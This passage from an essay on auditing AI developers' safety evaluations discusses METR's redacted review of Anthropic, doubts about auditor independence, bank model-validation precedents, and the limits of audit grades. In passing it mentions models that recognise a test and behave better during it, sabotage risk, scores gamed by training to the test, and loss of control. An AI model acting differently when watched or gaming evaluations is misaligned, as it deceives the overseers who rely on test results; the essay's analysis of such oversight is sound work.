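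The public has to take much of the new evidence on trust, however. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Other auditors should insist on the same right, because readers who know what kind of evidence is missing can at least judge how much they have to take on the auditor's word.

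*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's word doesn't provide enough assurance. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. The last point is the most serious for evaluation claims, because an auditor who can lose access may hesitate to stop an audit. METR has called one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequately supported, which is some evidence that it hasn't hesitated so far.

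### Model validation in banks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Another banking practice, model validation, is a closer precedent for checking evaluation claims. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose in a market crash, and people other than the models' developers check those models.

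In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on how banks should check and document their models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have no stake in the result and enough influence to get a model changed. The guidance called for validators to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor whether it kept working as intended, and compare its predictions with what later happened. Banks were also to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development or recently retired, and enough documentation for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and where it might fail.

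Much of this would suit an AI developer. The inventory resembles a run register, and the comparison with later events would mean checking the 2.0% against the harmful replies that real users get. Under the guidance, a bank that bought a model from a vendor who wouldn't reveal its inner workings still had to validate it, using the vendor's test results and the bank's own performance data. Companies that build products on another firm's AI model are in the same position.

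J.P. Morgan's losses in 2012 show that having validators isn't enough. The bank's investment office adopted a new model for estimating how much its trades could lose in a day, which roughly halved the estimate. According to the bank's investigation, staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The validation team had approved the model under pressure to finish quickly. The trades later lost about $6 billion. A validator who recomputed the estimate from the raw data, as Lindqvist did with the 2.0%, would have had a good chance of finding the error.

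Unlike AI auditors, bank validators have a government supervisor who can demand their reports and penalise a bank that ignores them. Banks can also compare a forecast with known losses within months, whereas an AI developer may never learn how many people received dangerous instructions from its model without reporting it.

### Good records of a poor test

Some critics, including Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worry that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Companies do report scores on behavioural tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether the models were simply trained to do well on them.

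The objection correctly identifies a limit on what an audit grade can mean. Suppose all 1,000 of the developer's requests were blunt, one-sentence questions in English. Lindqvist could confirm every digest and verdict, but readers would still learn little from the 2.0% figure about how the model responds to a patient user who spreads a request over ten messages. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it creates a similar problem. METR (2026) raised this concern about Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

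People discover that a test is poor by examining its records. In an older account of its own testing, Anthropic describes a test for social bias on which its models seemed to do very well. Staff looked into the result and found that the models weren't really answering the questions, so the scores were "technically unbiased" but "completely useless". They could see this because they had the models' answers as well as the score.

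The objection is therefore more about how auditors write their conclusions than about whether developers should keep records. Lindqvist can add a paragraph to the audit report saying that the test used single messages in English, that nobody tried to persuade the model after it refused, and that the grade doesn't cover users who would try. For claims about loss of control, where Cotra's criticism is strongest, an auditor may have to grade the score as supported but decline to grade the safety conclusion the company draws from it.
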